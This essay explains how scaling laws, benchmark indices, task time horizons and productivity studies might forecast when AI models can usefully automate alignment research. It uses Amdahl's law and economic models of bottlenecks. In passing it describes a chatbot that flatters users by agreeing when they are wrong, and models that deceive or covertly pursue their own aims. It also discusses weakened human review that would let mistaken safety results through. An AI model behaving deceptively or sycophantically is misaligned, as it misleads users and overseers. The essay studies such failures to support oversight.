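# Forecasting when AI models become useful for alignment research from scaling measurements

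## What is being forecast, and why does the date matter?

Alignment research aims to make AI systems do what people intend and to check that they do. The field is young and has few experts, and since 2022 some of them have proposed that AI systems should do much of the work. An AI system that does alignment research with little or no human help is called an automated alignment researcher. Nobody can use one until models are good enough at research, so the proposal depends on a forecast of when models will become useful for this work. It is an open question whether that date can be predicted from how their capabilities have grown so far.

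As an example of the work, suppose a team suspects that a chatbot agrees with its users even when they are wrong. One researcher writes code to ask the chatbot a few thousand questions, with and without a hint of what the user believes, and count how often the answer changes. The team retrains the chatbot and the count falls by half. Someone then has to interpret the result. The chatbot may have become more honest in general, or the training may have changed only its answers to questions that resemble the test. The team must then decide whether to try a harder test, examine the model's internal workings, or study a different and more dangerous failure.

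These tasks differ in how easily anyone can tell good work from bad. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, a 2026 paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues call a task crisp if it has clear success criteria and experts agree on the answer, and fuzzy otherwise. Coding an experiment is mostly crisp, but interpreting the result and choosing the next question are fuzzy. They argue that alignment has more fuzzy work than ordinary AI research because nobody can safely release a dangerous system to see how it behaves. Researchers instead study substitutes, such as tests on weaker models, and have to judge how much these reveal. Even the coding involves small judgement calls about which behaviour to look for and how to present it.

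### Leike's proposal

Jan Leike, then head of alignment at OpenAI, set out the plan in 2022. He suspected that humans might not be able to solve alignment completely without help, so he suggested a smaller goal, which he called a minimal viable product for alignment. This would be an AI system just aligned enough to trust with alignment research and just capable enough to speed that research up. People could use it to align more capable systems, then use those systems to align the next ones.

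He began by arguing that alignment teams had more promising projects than researchers to pursue them. A laboratory cannot quickly hire more experts when too few exist, but it can buy more compute (the computing power used to train and run models), and once models do research, more compute leads to more alignment progress. Models also work faster than people and can try many things in parallel.

Leike also thought it easier to judge an idea than to have one. A researcher who could never have invented a certain method might still recognise it as the best of 100 or a million suggestions from a model. How far this holds for alignment is disputed. If it holds, the system need not be smarter than the best human experts, and people need not supply any fundamentally new idea. Leike argued that the system also would not need access to the open internet, or perfect alignment in every respect, to be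 very helpful.

The drawback he took most seriously was that much of alignment research resembles ordinary machine learning research, so a system that helps with one will probably help with the other, and might speed up AI progress more than alignment. He answered that companies would automate machine learning research anyway. In 2022 he judged that models were nowhere near able to do alignment research better than humans.

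A year later, Leike was co-leading OpenAI's Superalignment team, which had given itself four years to solve the problem. In the interview *Superalignment with Jan Leike*, Daniel Filan asked him what a "human-level" alignment researcher would be. Leike replied that AI systems do not have human skills in human proportions. Language models were already vastly better than people at translation and at knowing facts, he said, but significantly worse at arithmetic. A system's pattern of strengths and weaknesses across kinds of task is called its capability profile. Because this profile is uneven, Leike pictured his team handing over one kind of task that everybody did at a time, rather than models replacing team members one by one. The humans would concentrate on whatever tasks were left.

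Leike divided the tasks of alignment research into the engineering that any machine learning group does, such as implementing experiments, running them and looking at the results, and the work specific to alignment, such as working out which experiments would improve human supervision of AI and deciding what to do after finishing a paper. He expected the AI industry to automate the engineering without his help, and saw it as his team's job to automate the rest. He thought researchers could do this by giving a model small, self-contained tasks and combining the answers, so the model would not need to pursue goals over years. Filan objected that nobody can decide what to do next without a view of the whole project. Leike replied that people could write the wider goals into the model's instructions and judge each suggestion as it came.

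On this view, the outcome depends on the order in which models gain skills as they grow. Leike called that order an empirical question and offered no scaling formula for it. He told Filan that it is really difficult to know, and he hoped that the growing body of work on predicting capabilities would give some chance of foreseeing what the next model could do. His team had tried GPT-4, OpenAI's best model at the time, and had not found it very useful. In another interview that year, with Rob Wiblin of the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, he said that he wanted to stay agnostic about the date and be ready when it came.

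Preparing takes substantial resources, and the right preparation depends on how much time is left. In *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, Joe Carlsmith worries most about AI labour making capability research far faster while alignment research still depends on slow and scarce humans. The humans would then run out of time unless alignment turned out to need little work or developers held back a great deal. A laboratory that expects useful models next year should be building the means to check their work now, while one that expects them in ten years might do better to train more people.

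### Three families of scaling measurement

Forecasters try to estimate the date by extrapolating from scaling measurements. A scaling measurement is any measurement of capability, repeated across models, whose trend they can extend over compute or time.

In the oldest family, researchers plot a model's error against its training compute. A language model reads and writes tokens, units of text that are often a word or part of a word, and it learns by predicting the next one. Its error, called the loss, is the average of −ln *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a loss of about 1.39. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates performance to the model's size, training data or compute, typically of the form *L*(*C*) = *E* + *A*·*C*^(−*α*). Here *L* is the loss, *C*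 is the compute, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of compute removes, and *A* and *α* are constants fitted to past models. With an *α* of 0.05, chosen only for illustration, ten times the compute would remove about 11% of the reducible part, *A*·*C*^(−*α*). Loss averages over all text, so a drop from 1.8 to 1.7 does not show whether the model can choose a good research question. Some researchers therefore plot accuracy on a particular task against compute, which comes closer to measuring a skill that somebody needs.

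Another family follows combined benchmark scores over time. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a rule for scoring them. A single benchmark can't track progress for long, because early models score almost nothing and later ones almost full marks. Analysts therefore merge many benchmarks into one index by finding the capability number for each model and the difficulty for each benchmark that together best fit the scores. The Epoch Capabilities Index is an example, and Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, keeps its own version. In November 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, used Anthropic's version to estimate that the scores of Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. METR was confident that faster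 growth in training compute was not the cause. This illustrates a hazard of plotting scores against time, because a change in any of several causes can change the trend. Merging benchmarks also hides what each model is good at, so two models with the same index number may have quite different strengths.

For coding, forecasters have relied most on task length. METR times skilled humans on a set of tasks, then finds the length of task that a model completes at a stated success rate, usually 50% and sometimes 80%. That length is the model's time horizon. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, uses time horizons to forecast when AI will reach the "automated coder" milestone, the point at which an AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI for their work. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead (2026) called the time horizon the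 best single piece of evidence for forecasting coding automation, despite its flaws, and put its current doubling time at 4 to 4.5 months.

The forecast date also depends on how long a horizon an automated coder is assumed to need. Kokotajlo cut his requirement, at 80% success, from three years to one because Claude Opus 4.6 had impressed him. With a steady doubling time of four months, that brings the date forward by about six months, even though the measured trend is unchanged. By August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, were calling this assumption a huge weakness, because it is unclear which horizon corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite one does. Ramez Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that tasks a machine can mark as right or wrong are tidier than real work, so extrapolating from them greatly overstates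 the length of research task that models manage inside AI companies.

None of these families measures alignment research itself. Each gives a trend line, and someone still has to decide which point on it counts as "useful".

### Four meanings of "useful"

Models have already met the lowest bar, which is to be a helpful tool that researchers would rather work with than without. In *Alignment is not solved* (January 2026), Leike, by then at Anthropic, reported an informal poll from around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 the previous November. Alignment managers said they would give up 10–25% of their headcount to keep their AI assistants and coding tools. If output is proportional to headcount, they valued the tools as much as an extra 11–33% of work from each remaining person. These are guesses from a handful of managers at one company, but they probably wouldn't have answered this way if the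 tools were useless.

At this level, a laboratory should mostly prepare good targets. Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, found that AI agents could reduce failures such as deception when public benchmarks already measured them. Cotton-Barratt (2026), in *Three types of automated alignment work*, argues that automating experiments will come without special effort because it takes much the same abilities as automating capability research. He therefore recommends that people work on specifying which numbers the experiments should improve.

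A measurable speed-up is a harder test, because it concerns how fast the whole research programme advances, not how people feel about their tools. The two measures can differ widely. The Indian Express reported that Anthropic employees who used the company's most capable internal model estimated that they were around 12 times as productive as they would be without AI. METR estimated that the company as a whole was making progress about twice as fast as before. *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) reports that METR would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the acceleration.

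AI research at one company may well have crossed this line by late 2026. The public evidence is thin. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) carries a notice that Anthropic redacted most of what METR found most informative. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reported that an Anthropic co-founder accepted that AI is speeding up the company's research but said "it's hard to say exactly how much". The estimate also covers AI research in general, so it does not establish that alignment research has sped up at all. Anyone who wants to know needs a record of how long alignment projects take now. A laboratory that finds a speed-up then has to decide how to divide the extra labour and compute between alignment and building stronger models.

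Carlsmith reads Leike's goal as AI labour that safely performs all the cognitive tasks of alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Leike's 2022 wording, a system that accelerates alignment research, is looser and could mean only a speed-up. But in 2023 he told Wiblin that the aim was to align a system roughly as smart as the smartest humans in the field.

The closest thing to a public forecast for this level is again about AI research in general. Lifland and colleagues consider AI a superhuman AI researcher roughly when a company would rather rely on AIs alone for its research than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. In November 2026 all of them thought this was likely to happen during 2027, assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown. Their estimates of the chance that AI would beat top human experts at virtually all tasks before 2028 ranged from 35%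 to 65%. Unlike Carlsmith's milestone, neither of these requires the AI to be safe. Neither is specific to alignment research, where experts disagree about which existing work is good.

Preparing for models to do expert-level work takes a long time. Carlsmith lists several things it needs, including ways to evaluate research when no experiment can settle whether it is right, examples of good alignment research to train on (the field has few), and work on tools and training for specific tasks. Without that work, a capable model may never perform as well as it could. He also lists compute, staff, and enough time to use the model once it exists.

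Full hand-over means that humans no longer play a meaningful part in ensuring the safety or quality of the research. Carlsmith distinguishes this from expert-level ability, since people could still check the work of a model that matched or exceeded the best human experts. Bowkis and colleagues sketch how the shift might happen. Early on, agents run experiments while humans set the targets and judge whether the evidence as a whole shows that the next model is safe. Later, the agents invent methods and metrics and increasingly write the safety assessments, while the humans act more like a funding body reading grant reports. In the plan they examine, humans hand over the main responsibility once agents outperform them at every relevant alignment task.

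No scaling measurement can date that point, because it depends on whether people have good grounds to trust the models as well as on what the models can do. A capability trend can at best give the earliest date at which hand-over would be possible. People also need to prepare for it differently, by developing safety assessments whose errors they can find before acting on them and methods for detecting a model that covertly pursues its own aims. A laboratory that adopts a coding tool a year late loses some productivity, but one that hands over a year early could deploy a misaligned system because of a mistaken safety assessment and may not get a second attempt.

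## How much of the work must a model do before research speeds up?

If a model did half of a researcher's work instantly, the research would go only twice as fast, because the other half would take as long as before. The speed-up depends on how much of the work models take over and how fast they do it. Most capability trends cover particular kinds of task, such as coding, so a forecaster also needs to know how researchers divide their time among tasks.

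### The speed-up formula

Suppose a project takes one unit of time when people do all of it. Let *f* be the share of that time that goes on tasks a model can take over, and let *s* be how many times faster those tasks become. The remaining work still takes 1 − *f*, and the automated work now takes *f*/*s*. The speed-up *S* is the old time divided by the new time:

*S* = 1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*s*)

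This is Amdahl's law, which computer engineers use to calculate how much faster a program runs when extra processors speed up only part of it. As *s* grows, *f*/*s* shrinks towards zero and *S* approaches 1/(1 − *f*). Automating 90% of the work can therefore make research at most 10 times faster. The limit is 100 times for 99% and 1,000 times for 99.9%.

This arithmetic is behind a remark Leike made to Filan while describing his plan to hand over one kind of task at a time. He said that to get a lot of work out of the system, you would want it to do 99 or 99.9% of the tasks, which would multiply research output by 10, 100 or 1,000. The limits assume that the model's share takes no time. If models did 99% of the work 10 times as fast as people, research would go about 9 times as fast overall. Also, *f* is a share of time, so counting tasks can mislead. A model may handle 99 of a team's 100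 kinds of task, but if the last one fills a fifth of the week, the team can't go more than 5 times as fast.

Suppose a project takes 100 hours, and models make coding, experiments and reading 20 times faster but don't speed up the other two tasks. The shares are invented for illustration.

| Task | Hours before | Hours with AI |
|---|---|---|
| Coding | 40 | 2 |
| Running and analysing experiments | 25 | 1.25 |
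| Reading | 10 | 0.5 |
| Choosing directions | 15 | 15 |
| Judging results | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 100 | 28.75 |

The project now goes about 3.5 times as fast. Choosing directions and judging results now take 87% of the time, up from 25%. If the first three tasks became 200 times faster instead of 20, the overall speedup would rise only to 3.9 times, and no improvement in those three alone could raise it above 4. A model that also halved the time for choosing and judging would raise the speedup from 3.5 to 6.2 times.

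This complicates extrapolation, because an exponential trend in coding ability produces a research speed-up that climbs and then levels off until models become good at some further kind of task. Suppose *s* doubles steadily for the first three tasks, from 1 to 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32. The overall speed-up then goes from 1 to 1.6, 2.3, 2.9, 3.4 and 3.7. The result is also sensitive to each task's share of the time. If choosing and judging took 10% of the time instead of 25%, the same twentyfold improvement in everything else would give an overall speed-up of 6.9.

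### What the formula leaves out

Somebody has to check the model's work. If checking takes a fifth as long as the automated tasks used to take, it adds 15 hours to the project above, and the speed-up falls from 3.5 to 2.3. However fast the models become, the speed-up can't exceed 2.5 unless checking gets faster too.

Compute can also limit the speed-up. A better model would not shorten the time researchers spend waiting for computers to finish. If that wait took up 10 of the 25 experiment hours in the original example, the speed-up would be 2.6. Leike told Filan that a big training run usually takes a few months. Faster researchers may also lengthen the wait by submitting more experiments than the machines can run.

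People also change what they work on when they use AI. Between February and April 2026, METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers, including 71 researchers and 129 academics and doctoral students. The median respondent reported working 3 times as fast with AI. When METR asked how much more valuable their work had become, the median answers were between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on the wording. METR had expected a gap, because people take on tasks that AI makes quick. For example, a researcher might build an interactive data dashboard that would once have taken too long, even though the project barely needs it.

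Suppose a researcher spends 30 hours of a 40-hour week working as before and the other 10 using AI to make dashboards that would have taken 200 hours by hand. The same output would have taken 230 hours without AI, so the researcher seems almost 6 times as fast, even though the dashboards hardly advanced the project. METR guessed that respondents to Anthropic's staff surveys had counted this way, which would lead them to overstate their productivity.

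Fast experiments might speed up research more than the formula predicts. A team that can run an experiment in an hour may test ten ideas instead of spending two days working out which is best. The formula assumes the time spent choosing directions is fixed, so it leaves out this saving, and the real limit in the example could be higher than 4. The saving applies only to questions an experiment can answer. Ten more tests on weak models won't show whether the results hold for dangerous ones, so someone still has to think that through carefully.

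### When one task cannot replace another

In economics, the elasticity of substitution, *σ*, measures how easily one input can replace another. When *σ* is above 1, the inputs are substitutes, so plenty of one makes up for a shortage of the other. When *σ* is below 1, they are complements, like left and right shoes, and the scarcer one limits output.

Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, use this idea to model software production as a chain of stages. Suppose AI multiplies the output of one stage by *A*, while people put the same effort into the next stage as before. The output of that next stage then grows by a factor

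*G* = (*θ*·*A*^*ρ* + 1 − *θ*)^(1/*ρ*), where *ρ* = (*σ* − 1)/*σ*

Here *θ* measures how strongly the next stage depends on the earlier one. Before AI arrives, 1% more input from the earlier stage raises output by about *θ*%. At *σ* = ½ the equation becomes the speed-up formula above, with *θ* in place of *f* and *A* in place of *s*. The simple formula therefore assumes a particular degree to which tasks can replace each other, and the limit changes a lot under other assumptions. With *θ* at 0.75 and unlimited AI output, *G* can reach 1.6 when *σ* is 0.25, 4 when *σ* is 0.5, and 64 when *σ* is 0.75. There is no limit when *σ* is 1 or above.

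The equation's estimate of the speedup is pessimistic because it assumes that human effort at each stage is fixed. A real team would move people from coding to whichever stage was slowing the work. Demirer and colleagues acknowledge that the fixed-effort assumption is a significant simplification. In research, though, moving people may be hard, because someone who codes well may not be good at choosing research directions.

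Aghion, Jones and Jones had already applied this reasoning to AI in 2019. Economists call the scarce tasks weak links. In *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, Jones (2026) notes that computers invert matrices extremely fast, but people must still decide which matrix to invert and which hypothesis to test. He argues that economic growth will not accelerate until machines take over the vast majority of the weak links. In *Past Automation and Future A.I.*, Jones and Tonetti (2026) find in their accounts of the US economy that machines' productivity at a given task has grown at least 3 percentage points a year faster than people's. The main benefit of automating a task is this faster improvement. The tasks that people keep improve slowly, so they take up a growing share of the time.

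Faster AI research could also produce better models, which would then take over more tasks. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, modelled such feedback loops and roughly estimated their strength. They concluded that the loops are getting stronger but cannot yet sustain an acceleration on their own. They also noted that models might get better at AI research benchmarks without improving at broader work, which would leave the tasks still done by humans as a bottleneck.

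### How gains shrink on the way to finished software

Software is a good place to look for bottlenecks because developers leave records at every stage, from lines of code to a released program. The studies below are ordered by stage, starting with the time to finish one task and moving towards the released program.

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial at METR with 16 expert developers, who worked on large open-source projects they had contributed to for five years on average. The developers listed 246 real tasks, averaging two hours each, and each task was randomly assigned to allow or forbid AI. Tasks took 19% longer when AI was allowed. The developers had expected AI to save them 24% of their time, and after the study they still believed it had saved them 20%.

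Screen recordings show that developers with AI spent less of their time writing code and looking things up, and more of it prompting the model, waiting for it and reading its output. They accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions and spent 9% of their time reviewing and cleaning up what it wrote. Becker and colleagues found signs that the developers' familiarity with their projects and the projects' size contributed to the slowdown. The models were mostly Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet, which are now badly out of date, so the 19% slowdown is weak evidence about today's tools and a less lasting finding than the developers' mistaken self-reports.

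In August 2025 METR (2026) began a second trial with newer tools, 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. Tasks took the returning developers 18% less time with AI (confidence interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the new developers 4% less (from 15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. METR believes the true gain is probably larger, because 30% to 50% of the developers said they had held back tasks that they did not want to do without AI. One avoided submitting tasks that would take 2 hours with AI and 20 without it. Some people refused to take part at all, though METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. As tools improve, it will become harder to find a fair comparison group.

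Finished code must be merged into the program before it is used. Developers submit it as a pull request, a proposed change that a colleague normally reviews first. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied 196,212 pull requests by 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told engineers in June 2025 to double their output with AI. By April 2026, pull requests per active developer had risen to 2.09 times their early-2025 level. To isolate the effect of AI, the researchers compared the change in each developer's output after adopting it with the change among developers whose AI use stayed the same in those months. Their main estimate was that adopting AI multiplied output by 1.46. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose when to adopt AI and how much to use it. The company also placed no limit on AI spending,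 and the researchers regard their figures as an upper bound for the industry.

Review became the bottleneck. The company produced 3.1 times as many pull requests with only 1.5 times as many reviewers, so each reviewer's load doubled. The share of pull requests reviewed by a human fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that received a written comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%. By the end, automated reviewers covered about 84% of pull requests. Pull requests labelled as AI-written took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging, after adjusting for size. The cause of such delays is unsettled. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations that found 11.8% more rounds of human review on AI-written code, but He and colleagues found no extra rounds.

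The company kept up partly by automating the checking as well as the coding. Developers did not reverse a larger share of their changes afterwards, so quality did not suddenly collapse. Slower damage, such as code becoming harder to maintain, is still possible.

Demirer and colleagues traced the effects of AI coding tools as far as releases, the packaged versions of a program that users can install. They matched developers who adopted the tools with similarly active developers from a year earlier, using data on more than 100,000 people on GitHub, a site for sharing code. The table shows the effects of two generations of tools separately, 21 to 30 weeks after adoption. Autocomplete suggests code as a developer types, while an interactive agent edits files and runs code as the developer supervises. A commit is a saved set of related changes.

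| Stage | Autocomplete | Interactive agents |
|---|---|---|
| Lines of code changed | +228% | +741% |
| Commits | +36% | +109% |
| Pull requests | +11% | +65% |
| Projects worked on | +14% | +26% |
| Releases | +10% | +20% |

When agents that work unattended are included, the combined gain was 180% for commits, 50% for projects and 30% for releases. Demirer and colleagues found that an elasticity of 0.25 fitted this pattern, which means that AI output and human effort are strong complements. They also found that the number of new apps had risen across four app marketplaces, but total use of apps in their first three months had not.

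Some of the shrinkage may come from the measurements. AI tools write wordier code, which inflates the count of lines, so the fall from commits to releases is better evidence of real shrinkage than the fall from lines. People may also adopt tools when they are about to be busy, in which case some of the extra output would have happened anyway. To check this, Demirer and colleagues looked at developers who adopted Docker, which doesn't use AI, and found a lasting 23% rise in commits. That is small compared with the effect of agents on commits, but about as large as their effect on releases.

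Forecasters also need to know whether output rises because the models improve or because people learn to use them. Demirer and colleagues could not separate the two causes. Among developers who adopted Claude Code soon after its launch, the gain in commits rose sharply once Claude Opus 4.5 came out, which suggests that better models were responsible. But a made-up release date showed as large an effect in their data as the real ones, and the gain from AI reached about double only after nine months of use. If learning matters that much, research output could trail model capability by most of a year.

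### From software to research

Alignment researchers may gain more from AI when coding than the developers in METR's first trial did. Their experiments often need new code that nobody will maintain for long, and AI seems to help most with newer code. A study by He and colleagues found that adopting AI raised output by 44% in repositories created since 2022. In older repositories, output rose by 12%, which was too small an increase to distinguish from zero.

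The software figures are a weaker guide to the rest of the work. Demirer and colleagues warn that their estimates may not hold in other fields, though they expect the same logic to apply to ideas, with AI proposing designs and people choosing among them. More of alignment research is fuzzy than of software work, so checking probably takes a larger share of the time and limits the speed-up more.

The closest direct evidence is METR's survey, in which more than half the respondents were researchers or academics. A gain in value of 1.4 to 2 times is plausible, but I lean towards the lower end.

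The estimates are self-reported, and only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied. METR's own staff, who know how wrong such guesses have been, gave the lowest figures of any group.

Human review of AI research code is already declining. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined public repositories from 224 organisations that work on AI. People other than the author reviewed about 80% of the pull requests that showed no sign of AI use. The typical rate for AI-assisted pull requests was 8.1 percentage points lower, but this gap disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor. Among contributors the paper calls fleet operators, the review rate fell from about 50% in early 2024 to below 30%. Skipping review saves time, but in alignment research it also makes mistaken safety results harder to catch.

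## How well does training scale predict what a model can do?

The speed-up depends on which tasks models can take over, so a forecaster has to estimate how good future models will be at each one. Training compute is an attractive place to start because a developer chooses it before the model exists. Researchers can predict a model's loss from its compute very well, but they predict its scores on particular tasks less well and struggle most with skills that smaller models barely show. Knowing the next few years' training budgets is therefore not enough to work out when models will be able to run an experiment or interpret one.

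### Predicting the loss

Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Let *N* be the number of parameters and *D* the number of tokens processed during training. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, so the compute *C* is roughly 6*ND*.

Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, trained models with up to 1.5 billion parameters on up to 23 billion tokens. The loss followed a power law in each of model size, dataset size and training compute, as long as the other two were not limiting performance.

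| What limits the model | Formula for the loss | Effect of a tenfold increase |
|---|---|---|
| Parameters | *L*(*N*) = (*N*₀/*N*)^0.076 | Loss falls 16% |
| Training tokens | *L*(*D*) = (*D*₀/*D*)^0.095 | Loss falls 20% |
| Compute | *L*(*C*) = (*C*₀/*C*)^0.050 | Loss falls 11% |

The values of the fitted constants *N*₀, *D*₀ and *C*₀ depend on how the researchers split text into tokens. The exponents matter more for forecasting. They are so small that halving the loss would take about a million times the compute, even with the best division between parameters and data.

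These formulas can't hold forever, because they would let the loss reach zero, and nobody can predict every next word of a text. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, fitted a formula with a floor to the results of more than 400 models:

*L*(*N*, *D*) = *E* + *A*/*N*^*α* + *B*/*D*^*β*

As before, *E* is the part of the loss that no amount of training removes. The term *A*/*N*^*α* is the extra loss from having only *N* parameters, and *B*/*D*^*β* is the extra loss from training on only *D* tokens. Fitting the formula gives the values of *A*, *B*, *E*, *α* and *β*.

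Kaplan and colleagues concluded that a developer with ten times the compute should make the model 5.5 times as large and train it on 1.8 times as many tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues concluded instead that the model size and the number of tokens should each increase by a factor of about 3.2. To test this, they trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. That took roughly as much compute as Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters and 300 billion training tokens. Chinchilla did better than Gopher on a wide range of tasks, including by more than 7 percentage points on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects.

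Kaplan and colleagues' data were clean and fell on straight lines, but their extrapolation misled people who were building much larger models. Many of their models were small, and they used one training schedule for runs of every length. Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, found that small models are very sensitive to settings such as the learning rate, which controls how much each training step changes the parameters. They saw no scaling law when they tried 4 combinations of settings at each model size, but got an accurate one with 256. They warn that even then, extrapolating the loss compounds small errors. It is also unclear how precise the older fits were, because *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024) partly reconstructed Hoffmann and colleagues' data and disputed their confidence intervals.

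A developer that controls every detail of training can still predict a large model's loss from much smaller models. The *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) describes how OpenAI forecast GPT-4's final loss on a collection of the company's own code, using models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute. OpenAI made the forecast shortly after the training run began, without looking at any results from the run, and the forecast was highly accurate.

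### Why loss does not reveal a skill

Because loss averages over all text, a large change in one skill can have little effect on it. Suppose one token in a thousand depends on a certain kind of reasoning, and a better model raises the probability of the right token in those cases from 0.1 to 0.9. The average loss falls by (ln 9)/1000, or about 0.002. By Kaplan and colleagues' formula, doubling the number of parameters cuts the loss by about 5%, which is a drop of 0.1 for a model with a loss of 2. That drop is more than 40 times as large as the one from the new skill, so the skill would not be noticeable in the overall loss.

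In *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models*, Ganguli, Hernandez and colleagues (2022) found that a model's general performance improved smoothly with scale while some specific skills changed abruptly. They compared this with weather forecasting, where seasonal averages are much easier to predict than conditions on a particular day.

According to work that Lourie and colleagues build on, models that reach the same loss on the same training data have the same abilities, even if they differ in size or design. Loss is therefore a good way to compare existing models trained on the same data, but it doesn't show which abilities a model would have at a loss that no model has reached.

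Loss can be a misleading way to compare models trained on different data. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) compared the scores of models trained on two collections of text, C4 and RedPajama, on a test of conversational question answering. At the same loss on web text, the RedPajama models scored higher than the C4 models, but at the same loss on computer code, they scored lower.

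### From loss to a task score

To forecast an actual score, researchers often use two steps. They predict the loss from the model's size and data, then convert the loss into accuracy with an S-shaped curve:

Accuracy = *b* + *a* / (1 + e^(*k*(*L* − *L*₀)))

In this formula, *b* is the score from guessing, and *a* is the difference between that and the best possible score. *L*₀ is the loss at which the model's score is halfway between the two, and *k* sets how steep the curve is. The curve is flat at both ends because a very weak model does no better than guessing and a very strong one is already close to the best possible score.

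Suppose a test has four options per question, so that *b* is 25% and *a* is 75%, and that *L*₀ is 1 and *k* is 10. Accuracy then rises by about one percentage point as the loss falls from 1.6 to 1.4, but by 29 points as it falls from 1.2 to 1.0. If the first step gets the loss wrong by 0.05, the predicted accuracy hardly changes at the bottom of the curve but is off by 9 points in the middle.

Bhagia, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders*, tested the method on models whose actual scores they could check. They trained 16 small models with between 190 million and 1.3 billion parameters, using four different amounts of data for each size. They measured a separate loss for each task instead of general loss. This task loss is higher when the model assigns a lower probability to the correct answer. They then predicted the scores of two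 larger models, with 7 billion and 13 billion parameters. The 13-billion model took about 200 times as much compute to train as the largest of the small models, and all 16 small models together took less than 1% of the compute used for the two larger ones.

| Task | Subject | Error, 7-billion model (points) | Error, 13-billion model (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | Exams in 57 subjects | 0.6 | 0.3 |
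| PIQA | Everyday physical reasoning | 0.8 | 0.9 |
| Social IQa | Social situations | 1.2 | 1.7 |
| HellaSwag | Completing descriptions of events | 1.2 | 2.1 |
| CommonsenseQA | General common sense | 3.1 | 3.5 |
| OpenBookQA | Elementary science | 5.2 | 3.7 |
| ARC-Easy | School science, easier questions | 8.0 | 10.0 |
| ARC-Challenge | School science, harder questions | 10.4 | 11.1 |

The average error was about 4 percentage points, which is good for a forecast that takes so little compute. On the two ARC tests, the models did much better than predicted. Bhagia and colleagues predicted that the 7-billion-parameter model would score 51.5% on ARC-Challenge, but it scored 61.9%, because their first step overestimated the loss and their second underestimated the accuracy for a given loss.

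They had also chosen tasks on which the method could work. They left out two benchmarks because the small models' scores did not rise steadily. They also scored every test by checking which answer the model gave the highest probability, instead of using the usual exam format of listing the options and asking for a letter. Models can't handle the lettered format until they have several billion parameters, so the small models' scores on it would have given them almost nothing to extrapolate.

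In an earlier study of more models, Epoch AI's *How predictable is language model benchmark performance?* (2023), David Owen collected results for 36 model sizes from 11 model designs, spanning five orders of magnitude of compute. He fitted curves to the weaker models and checked them against the stronger ones. When he forecast performance across a tenfold increase in compute, the average error was 6 percentage points on benchmark scores combined across tasks. Single tasks were less predictable. He could forecast more than half of them with an error below 10%, but the error was far larger on some, especially multiple-choice tasks.

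Combining tasks probably helps because an unexpected jump on one offsets a shortfall on another. A forecaster of research speed-ups can't rely on this, since one task that models do badly can hold back the whole project. Even Owen's combined forecasts left a wide range. He estimated that models would pass the human level on BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks, at around 6 × 10²⁵ operations, but he was 90% confident only at 5 × 10²⁶, about eight times as many. Converting that range to a date also requires guessing when a developer will use that much computation to train one model.

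### Other routes to a score

OpenAI skipped the loss when it predicted GPT-4's coding ability. It used HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, and measured the pass rate, the share of a model's attempts at a problem that work. From models with at most a thousandth of GPT-4's compute, the company fitted the formula

−(average of ln(pass rate)) = *α*·*C*^(−*k*)

where *α* and *k* are positive constants. As compute grows, the right-hand side shrinks towards zero and the pass rate approaches 100%. OpenAI sorted the problems into six groups by how well smaller models did on them, and registered its predictions before training finished. It reported very accurate predictions for the third-easiest group and nearly as good ones for most of the others. The main miss was on the easiest problems, where GPT-4 did worse than expected.

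This is one of the best advance predictions on record, but it left out the 15 hardest problems. To estimate a pass rate, OpenAI needed every small model to solve each problem at least once in many attempts. The method therefore predicts how much more reliably a model will solve problems that much weaker models solve occasionally. OpenAI wrote that certain capabilities remained hard to predict, such as performance on a test where earlier models had got worse as they grew, until GPT-4 reversed the trend.

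*Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto, 2024) analyzed benchmark scores for 77 published models, because outsiders can't train a series of small copies of somebody else's model. The models came from 21 families, each a set of models that one developer trained in the same way at different sizes. Three underlying factors explained about 97% of the variation in scores, and one of them, which resembled general ability, explained nearly 80% alone.

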